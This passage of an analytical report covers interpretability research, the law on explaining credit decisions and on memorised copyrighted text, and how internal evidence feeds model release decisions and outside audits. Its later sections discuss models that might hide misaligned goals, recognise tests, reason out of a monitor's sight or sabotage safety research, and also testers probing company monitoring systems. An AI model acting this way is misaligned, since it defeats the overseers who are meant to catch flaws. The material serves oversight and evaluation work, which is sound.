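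Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, provide another standard to beat. They pushed three models towards each of 24 traits and measured how the other traits changed. The side effects of fine-tuning two of the models best predicted those of the same fine-tuning on the third, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect match in order). Prompting a model to have the trait and measuring the side effects gave 0.58, and forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 reached only about 0.35. Some side effects were unwelcome. For example, training for cooperation made models more willing to help with harmful requests.

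### Learning chess from AlphaZero

A model trained on millions of games or DNA sequences may have learned a pattern that no specialist has noticed. Interpretability might let people find and learn it too. Recovering known facts, as Goodfire did when it found the tree of life in Evo 2, is a useful check on the methods but teaches biologists nothing new.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new ideas in a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared its activations along the line of play it chose ($z^+$) with those along a line it rejected ($z^-$), and looked for a simple direction $v$ that was always at least as strong in the chosen line:

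$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top} z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top} z_t^{-} \ \text{ at every move } t$$

The researchers checked whether a direction represented something teachable by training an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that fitted it, then testing that version on new positions. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not account for them consistently better than grandmasters' games did, which left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

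Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a description of the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
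| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats the bishop to the square the grandmaster would have chosen straight away. The advanced pawn weakens the black king's position just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work.

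The players called some of the ideas new and unnatural, which is good evidence of novelty from such strong players. It is much less clear that they learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept and acknowledge that the first round may have primed the players to look for strange moves. Players could also have studied AlphaZero's surprising moves without anyone examining its activations. The weaker version of AlphaZero learned more from the selected positions than from random ones, but no grandmasters studied a random set for comparison.

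### A possible marker for Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes a more practical case. The company Prima Mente had built Pleiades, a model trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. A classifier based on Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. Its training group had 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

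Nine latents of a sparse autoencoder accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked the length of the DNA fragments. Goodfire had expected the classifier to depend mostly on methylation, one of those chemical marks. The researchers then built a much simpler classifier from 11 measurements of fragment length and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. It ranked a patient above a healthy person 78% of the time, compared with 55% for a similar classifier based on methylation. Combining fragment length with methylation and estimates of which cells the DNA came from raised this to 84%.

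With only 25 people, these figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 56 to 95% for fragment length and 29 to 79% for methylation, so fragment length may not be better. Fragment length could also reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. The finding seems to be new for Alzheimer's, although cancer researchers already use fragment length for early detection. The separate study is a partial check, but the same team did the analysis. Larger tests were under way when Goodfire published, and the trade publication GEN reports that Prima Mente is following people over time.

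Interpretability may have saved the researchers time without being essential. They tested fragment length, methylation and cell type with the same simple procedure, so anyone who had thought to include fragment length could have found the same result without examining Pleiades's internals. Goodfire presents the method as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first. That is a fairer description than the claim in its *Life Sciences* that the work is the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model. Goodfire is also working with the Mayo Clinic on genomic models, partly in the hope of finding new disease markers.

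### What would be convincing

To assess prediction, researchers could publish forecasts before anyone trains or tests the model. One team would have the model's activations and the planned training data, while another, with equal time and computing power, would have only the data and the results of similar training on other models. Both would estimate the change in each of a long list of traits, including traits for which nobody had made a vector. Some datasets should look harmful but do no harm, as Vetter and colleagues' villain stories mostly did. If the first team's forecasts were more accurate across several models, and especially on changes that surprised everyone else, that would be strong evidence that its understanding went beyond the cases it had studied. A similar test could cover unfamiliar inputs, if both teams made their forecasts before running the model on them.

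Before a finding counts as a scientific discovery, specialists need to confirm that the idea is new, and an independent group needs to test it on fresh data with the analysis fixed in advance. Testing the Alzheimer's marker on 400 people instead of 25 would narrow the confidence interval from about 39 percentage points to about 10. Researchers would then need laboratory experiments to explain why the disease changes the fragments. To find out whether interpretability was needed, a second team could search the same data using the model's predictions but not its activations. In chess, a second group of grandmasters could study equally difficult AlphaZero puzzles chosen without the concept directions. If they improved as much as the first group, the improvement would have come from studying AlphaZero's moves.

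## What existing law asks for: explanations of decisions and copies in model weights

Someone whose loan application is rejected may want to know why, and an author may want to know whether a model's weights contain a copy of their book. Advocates of interpretability hope it can help answer both questions. Courts and regulators have to answer them under existing law, so we can compare what the law requires with what interpretability methods can provide.

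### Who must explain what to whom

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. The person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the controller, the organisation responsible for processing their data.

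The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) explains what that phrase requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that suggested very good credit, and its only explanation was that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An expert for the Vienna court thought that, to check this explanation, CK needed the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

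The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and clear enough to help her contest the decision. A formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Dun & Bradstreet could not use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

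A lender therefore can't comply by handing a customer a circuit diagram. But the words "actually applied" amount to a demand for faithfulness.

If a firm believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court could examine far more than the customer can, including evidence about a model's internals.

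The EU's AI Act adds duties for uses it lists as high-risk, which include credit scoring, as Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. Under Article 13, the provider that develops a system must give the deployer, here the lender, instructions for using it. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, says these instructions must contain what the lender needs to explain a decision. Under Article 86, the lender must give an affected applicant "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. This right covers decisions in which a person had the final say, unlike the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

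The two articles have different starting dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. It did not postpone Article 86, which appears to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date under *Article 113*. On that reading, applicants gained a right to an explanation 16 months before providers have to give lenders the information needed to explain a decision.

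But the regulation also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. If a private lender's system is already on the market when those rules start, it will be exempt until its design changes significantly. A lender could therefore argue that Article 86 covers few systems yet. The GDPR may change too. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that a draft law amending it was still before the European Parliament in August.

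In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a creditor that refuses an application to give the applicant the principal reasons, or to say that the applicant can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so it is not enough to say that the applicant's score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no fixed number of reasons in its official interpretation, but says that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

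In 2022, the CFPB told lenders not to use complex algorithms that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for their credit decisions, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. The agency withdrew that guidance, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), on 12 May 2025, but the underlying rule, Regulation B, still requires lenders to give reasons. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of which removes that requirement.

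One change abolished the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend the harm. Two organisations are challenging the changes in court, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

Colorado will go further on 1 January 2027, when banks there will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*).

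### One refused loan, three answers

Suppose a lender's network starts every applicant at 75 points and approves loans at 60 or above. High debts cost 5 points and a recent late payment costs 5. A neuron that fires only when both are present takes off another 20. An applicant with both scores 45, so the lender refuses the loan. It could explain the refusal in any of these ways:

| Kind of answer | What the applicant learns | How the lender finds out |
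|---|---|---|
| Factors that counted | High debts and the late payment cost 15 points each | Compare scores with and without each factor, then divide the shared loss equally |
| Changes that would have altered the result | Without either one, the score would have been 70 and the loan approved | Change the application and run the network again |
| Internal mechanism | A neuron detects the combination and removes 20 points | Examine the network and intervene on the neuron |

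US law requires lenders to give the factors behind a decision. The Court of Justice suggested explaining what changes in a person's data would have led to a different result, though it left the Austrian court to decide what would be enough. Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires an explanation of the "main elements" of the decision, which a lender could presumably provide by giving both the factors and the changes. None of these laws requires the explanation to identify neurons in the model.

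The list of factors is less definite than it looks. Adding a late payment to a clean record lowers the score by 5 points, but removing it from this application raises the score by 25. The figure of 15 is the average of the two. Under the CFPB's interpretation, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. That works well for a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor separately. Here, 20 of the lost points arise only when both factors are present, so the lender has to choose how to divide them.

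A correct list of factors also doesn't show that the decision was right. If the 20-point penalty came from a quirk in the training data, the list would still be accurate but wouldn't reveal the mistake. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes research from Germany concluding that the most popular explanation methods cannot tell people whether a decision about them was wrong.

Knowing which changes would have altered the result is more useful to this applicant. If the late payment is a clerical error, she knows that correcting it would get her the loan. But there may be many such changes, and a lender could mention only the ones that are hardest to make or least embarrassing to itself.

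Knowing the mechanism adds almost nothing in this case. The network gives 75 with neither problem, 70 with either one alone and 45 with both, so running it on these cases reveals the combined penalty without examining its internals. A mechanistic explanation would also need checking, since several circuits can fit the same behaviour. Lan and colleagues name financial regulation as one of the fields where conflicting explanations would be unacceptable.

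### When internal evidence could help

Internal methods are more useful when nobody can change one fact in an application without changing others. For example, a model may infer both local house prices and the applicant's likely ethnic origin from an address. Replacing the address changes both, so researchers can't tell which one affected the score. They could instead look for a direction in the model's activations that represents ethnic origin, suppress it while keeping the information about house prices intact, and see whether the score changes.

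The result could matter legally, because the GDPR bars fully automated decisions based on ethnic origin except in limited circumstances. In the United States, the loss of the effects test may also make this kind of evidence more useful, because claimants who can no longer rely on unequal outcomes alone have more reason to investigate what a lender's model used. The problem extends beyond addresses. *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending.

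The experiment would need careful controls. If the direction for ethnic origin overlaps with the one for house prices, suppressing it changes both. If the score doesn't change, the model may also represent ethnic origin elsewhere.

A language model's stated reason for a decision may not describe how it reached that decision. If a model refuses a loan and writes that the applicant's debts were too high, the lender should first lower the debts in the application and rerun the model to see whether the decision changes. This test needs no access to the model's internals. If the result is surprising, activation patching could then help to explain it.

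Such work is best suited to a regulator or a court's expert. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. Few applicants could use a list of activations to challenge a decision, so someone would have to translate the finding into a statement about the applicant's data.

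### Measuring what a model has memorised

A language model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce the wording, or very nearly, rather than just the gist. To measure this, researchers can give the model the words that come before the passage and record the probability it assigns to each correct next token. Multiplying these gives the probability that it would produce the whole passage:

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

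If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 99%, it will produce all 50 about 61% of the time. At 90% per token, the figure drops to about 0.5%, and at 50% it is roughly one in a quadrillion. A model that is merely good at English will almost never reproduce a long, distinctive passage. But lists, standard legal wording and other predictable text can also have a high probability, so researchers need to compare a passage's probability with that of similar text the model has never seen.

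In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 3,000 experiments to measure memorisation of 200 books in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part, but there were exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had memorised all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only the book's first few words, it could produce almost the whole text verbatim, using a procedure with no random choices.

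This is very strong evidence that the book's wording can be recovered from the weights. A prompt of a few words can't contain a whole novel, and without random sampling the result can't be due to luck. The experiment needed the model's weights but didn't require an explanation of how its circuits work.

A model's weights can be much smaller than its training data and still have room for a verbatim copy of one book. Stored at two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, while the plain text of an 80,000-word novel takes up about half a megabyte. Developers sometimes argue that a model can't contain its training data because the data is much larger than the weights, but the difference in size only rules out a verbatim copy of all the data.

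A high probability doesn't show where the model learned the text. The training data may have included a pirated copy, a licensed copy or thousands of quotations on fan sites. The source matters for a claim that the developer copied a particular file, but much less for a claim that the weights now contain the book.

### Munich and London

In November 2025, two courts considered whether model weights can contain a copy of a work. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers sued over the lyrics of nine songs. The Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of the lyrics. It relied mainly on the chatbot's output, which simple prompts had shown to match the lyrics too closely for coincidence. The court held that it did not matter that the models stored the lyrics only as numerical values spread across their parameters.

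*Getty Images v Stability AI*, in the High Court in London, concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. It argued instead that bringing the model into the country meant importing an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that these weights were not one, because they did not store or reproduce the photographs, even though training had involved copying them.

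The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts applied different laws to different kinds of model. The Munich court could also compare lyrics line by line with the originals, while Getty's argument depended on how Stability AI had made the weights rather than on recovering photographs from them. Both rulings were open to appeal, and the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal that December.

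Cooper and colleagues argue that both sides in copyright disputes make sweeping claims that oversimplify memorisation. Their results suggest that courts should ask whether a particular model contains a particular work. A judge could reasonably find that Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of a little-known novel.

### Could locating or removing the text change the outcome?

If a model readily reproduces a book, a claimant has little need to show which weights are responsible. Locating the text in the weights would matter more when no ordinary prompt produces it. The most convincing demonstration would then be an intervention that made the model output the passage, because the court could compare that output with the original, as the Munich court did.

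The intervention must not supply the text. Training a steering vector on a chapter, for instance, could put part of the chapter into the vector. Researchers should therefore repeat the procedure on a comparable model that was not trained on the book. If that model also produces the passage, the experiment doesn't show whether the first model had stored it.

A developer gains little from searching a model's weights for a book and not finding it, but could gain more from removing the text. A filter that blocks song lyrics leaves the weights unchanged, so on the Munich court's reasoning the model would presumably still contain a copy. Editing or retraining the weights might remove the copy, but the experiments on dangerous knowledge show that a model can stop producing something and then produce it again after brief training on unrelated examples. A court might have to decide whether a book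 that can be recovered this way is still in the weights.

Before relying on an edit to remove the book from the model, the developer should measure again how likely the model is to produce the book's passages, using many different prompts, and repeat the measurement after briefly training the model on unrelated text. The developer should then compare the results with those from a model trained without the book. If the edited model produces passages that the other model can't, the edit only hid them.

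Even complete removal would mostly affect what the developer may distribute afterward. It would not undo copies made during training, and the developer could not edit versions of an open model that people had already downloaded.

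## Internal evidence in release decisions and outside audits

Some rules govern whether a developer may release a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers wrote many of these rules for themselves, and the EU has added binding ones. Anthropic includes evidence from a model's internals in its plans, but none of the company policies or EU rules described below makes a release depend on such evidence.

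### What developers have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, lists dangerous capabilities and gives Anthropic's own plans for each, along with its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that could automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic plans to assess its models' behaviour and tendencies, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability". In its recommendations for the industry, which don't mention interpretability, Anthropic says developers should make a strong argument that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and suggests supporting it with access restrictions, monitoring and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive.

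Even Anthropic's own plan is less firm than it looks. According to a footnote, this part of the policy only summarises commitments made elsewhere. The matching commitment was a goal in the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company aimed by 1 October 2026 to use interpretability in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It had only moderate confidence in this part of the goal, partly because interpretability work on a new model might not be finished by the release date.

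Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. Anthropic (2026) reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, included interpretability evidence. The update doesn't include how often interpretability revealed something that behavioural tests had missed. The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did reveal something they had missed, so the standard can be met.

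Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises to make a good argument but also decides what counts as one.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report when the report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Anthropic said in a securities filing in November 2026 that it had met that threshold, so the requirement should apply to its next heavily redacted report. Reviewers receive a nearly complete version and can ask questions, but the policy doesn't guarantee them access to the model. If the report relied on a probe or a natural language autoencoder, they could criticise the reasoning but might not be able to repeat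 the measurement.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) ties safeguards to a model's measured capabilities, and an internal group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) comes closer to describing a gap that interpretability might fill. It proposes automated monitoring of the chain of thought as a first defence against models that could scheme. It adds that models able to do such reasoning where a monitor can't detect it may need more safeguards, which are still being researched. Neither version makes examining a model's internals a condition of release.

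According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's since 2023, and governments have used these frameworks as a foundation for regulation. Anything developers leave out of their policies may therefore also be missing from the law.

### Fitting internal evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer starts with a claim such as "this model will not sabotage our research", breaks it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and attaches evidence to each. Readers can then see which evidence the conclusion depends on and what would follow if some of it were wrong.

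Anthropic avoids the term. When it published its first report on sabotage risk in 2025, Anthropic explained that "safety case" might imply it had shown the risk to be below a level set in advance, when it was only describing the risk as it saw it. But its later report on Claude Opus 4.6 has much the same structure. It rests on four general claims, which METR, the independent evaluator, rated in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026):

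| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the analysis | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained in this way are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Yes |
| The alignment assessment, which included interpretability, found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Yes |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
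| Limits on its unwritten reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Yes |

METR uses "significant issues" to mean problems that make a claim meaningfully uncertain without changing the report's main conclusion. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible.

Anthropic used its interpretability work as evidence for the second claim, but finding nothing is reassuring only if the third claim is also true. METR was not convinced of the third claim. It thought the model could probably recognise artificial tests, and it knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed.

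Internal evidence might therefore be more valuable for the third and fourth claims. Researchers could weaken a model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes, or measure how much it can reason without writing out its steps. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, has separate sections on the model's capacity for opaque reasoning and for keeping secrets.

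A developer who cites a deception probe's negative result in a safety case would have to show that the probe detects deception planted in that model, that natural deception would produce a similar signal, and that the probe works in the situations where people will use the model. If any of these were false, the result would add little to the safety case, however accurate the probe had been in the laboratory.

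METR also pointed out that Anthropic had not specified how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would be evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a criterion, outsiders cannot tell what result would have stopped the release.

Timing is another difficulty. METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents, evidence that didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. Two months later, METR (2026) disagreed more strongly with another part of Anthropic's reporting. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. Under Anthropic's policy, such a finding must be published but doesn't block anything by itself.

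### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong in this category if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, these companies must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article doesn't mention interpretability. A company might have to use interpretability if it became part of the state of the art for evaluating some risk, but its mixed results so far make it hard to argue that this has happened.

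The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets other software send requests to the model. Article 92 doesn't mention weights or activations, but "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough for the Commission to ask for them.

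A company that wanted to refuse could point to Annex VII of the Act, which lets an independent assessor of some high-risk systems examine the trained model, "including its relevant parameters", once other ways of checking have failed. It could argue that legislators would have used similar words in Article 92 if they had meant the same thing. Refusing would be risky, because Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to provide access.

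The EU's Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code doesn't specify what each requires. An evaluator who wants to run experiments on activations would therefore have to persuade the developer that the risk calls for such experiments.

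### Research, auditors and bills in the United States

The US government has supported interpretability mainly as research. Its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 acknowledged that developers do not understand well how frontier models work internally. It recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA, but did not require developers to use the results.

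The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor of internal controls might confirm that a company ran the tests it promised but not examine the model itself. The standards and each company's agreement with its auditor will determine whether auditors can study activations.

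Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The third proposal is a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act.

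The main provisions of these bills concern who evaluates a model and who can block it, more than which methods the evaluators use. Of the three, the SAFE AI Act looks the most promising for interpretability, because resident evaluators could study a model on the company's own computers. But they would also need the right to run experiments on it.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require developers to engage outside evaluators. The company also plans to publish a proposal on embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026, which is meant to cover who pays them, what access they need and how to protect their independence.

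### How much an auditor gets to see

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to prompt a model. An auditor can try only a tiny share of possible prompts and mostly has to guess which ones will cause trouble. With access to the internals, the auditor can calculate which changes to an input or activation would push the model towards a harmful answer, and can fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the documentation, data and internal results that show how the developer built and tested the model.

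Charnock and colleagues divide access to the model into three levels. Each level allows a different set of internal methods:

| Level | What an evaluator can do | Internal methods this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought | None |
| Grey-box | Also see token probabilities and some activations, and fine-tune the model on chosen data | Probes, if the developer supplies activations from suitable layers |
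| White-box | View and change any activation, and fine-tune the model towards any objective | Activation patching, steering, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing |

A natural language autoencoder is harder for outsiders to build because it consists of two additional copies of the model. Even with white-box access through an interface, they would probably need the developer's help to train one.

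Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates and grey-box access for models with significantly greater capabilities. White-box access might suit models that represent a step change, or cases where the release decision depends on the evaluation. They cite experiments in which attacks on a model's internal states exposed dangerous abilities or misaligned behaviour that ordinary prompting had missed.

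Auditors have good reason to want white-box access, but they may not need it for every audit. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* reports that sampling a model's answers is enough for many current evaluations, though perhaps not for similar evaluations of future models. Access to internals also can't replace other information. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, every team that succeeded found its crucial evidence in the training data.

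Time also limits what outside auditors can do. The Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In a week, auditors can run tools they already have, but they would struggle to train a dictionary for a new model, test what its latents mean and investigate anything odd. During a longer audit, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the released version could differ from the one the auditors studied.

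### Security and trade secrets

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and access to activations and gradients (measures of how small changes affect the output) may allow someone to reconstruct some of its weights. A leaked report on a safety filter's weak points would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge between them.

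Attackers also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* discloses two security incidents from earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

The usual answer is to let auditors study a model's internals without giving them a copy of the weights. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, and the auditor submits experiments through a restricted interface. For example, the auditor could ask the server to subtract a vector from the activations at layer 20 and return the model's answers to 500 prompts. Other safeguards include work on the developer's premises, temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably keep the risks manageable, though they take staff time to set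 up.

An interface makes the model harder to steal, but it lets the developer see what the auditor is testing, and the auditor can't easily tell whether the server is running the model that customers will use. Cryptographic methods could prove that a result came from a particular model without revealing its weights, but they need to become more efficient before auditors can rely on them at scale. To detect tampering by attackers, Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. Auditors might be able to use something similar.

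Trade secrets also matter less if only the auditor or regulator sees them. Sengupta and colleagues cite a proposal for "bounded opacity", under which people see as much of a system as their role requires. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to credit scoring, where an authority or court can examine information that the customer may not see.

Two recent exercises suggest that companies can give outsiders much deeper access than a public interface allows. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Later, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both cases. The exercises tested the companies' safeguards rather than a model's activations, but they raised many of the same confidentiality concerns that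 access to activations would.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to sabotage safety research. An audit wrongly reports the flaw in 5% of models that don't have it. A clean result is more reassuring if the audit has a higher catch rate, which is the share of flawed models in which it finds the flaw.

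In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such models, 100 have the flaw. The audit wrongly flags 45 of the 900 sound models and passes the other 855.

| | Audit catches 70% | Audit catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models that pass | 30 | 80 |
| Sound models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a model that passes is flawed | 3.4% | 8.6% |
| Chance that a flagged model is flawed | 61% | 31% |

In general, if $p$ is the chance of a flaw before the audit, $c$ the catch rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate, then

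$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

If an audit has a catch rate of 20%, a clean result hardly changes the regulator's estimate. An alarm raises it from 10% to 31%, so even a weak method can help to decide where to investigate.

The starting estimate also matters. If the regulator had put the chance of a flaw at 50%, a clean result from the better audit would still leave a 24% chance of one.

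To bring the chance down from 10% to less than 1%, the audit would have to catch more than 91% of flaws. If it found all 34 planted flaws in a test, that would support a catch rate of at least 91% with 95% confidence. If it missed any, it would need more test cases to support the same rate. That catch rate would apply only to flaws like the planted ones.

Internal methods will usually follow behavioural tests, so a regulator needs to know what share of the remaining flaws they catch. Suppose behavioural tests catch 70% of flaws and pass 30 flawed models and 855 sound ones, as above. If an internal audit with the same 5% false-alarm rate catches 70% of those 30, the chance that a model which passes both is flawed falls to 1.1%. If it catches only 20%, the chance is still 2.9%.

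### Why the catch rate is unknown

To calculate a catch rate, auditors need to know how many flaws there were to find. They know this for planted flaws, but those may be unusually easy to find, so the rate could be much too high. For natural flaws, they know only the ones that someone has discovered, while the regulator is worried about the undiscovered ones.

Two teams can roughly estimate how many flaws they have both missed by auditing the same model separately and comparing their findings. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second. If one team finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists, the second team has found 4 of the first team's 10. That suggests the second team finds about 40% of all flaws, so its 8 findings imply a total of about 20. Together the teams have found 14, which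 leaves about 6 that neither has found.

This works only if the teams' successes are independent and the flaws are about equally hard to find. If both teams use the same tools, they will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, so the estimate of how many remain will be too low. For example, two teams that both relied on sparse autoencoders might find nearly the same flaws and miss any that their dictionaries failed to represent.

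Auditors could also test their methods on flaws discovered after release. The developer would keep the old version of the model and have a team unaware of the flaw audit it with the tools available before release. Over several years, this would produce a record of how often each method missed real problems. The record would omit flaws that nobody ever found, but it would be much more informative than results from planted flaws alone.

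### What a regulator would need before relying on a clean result

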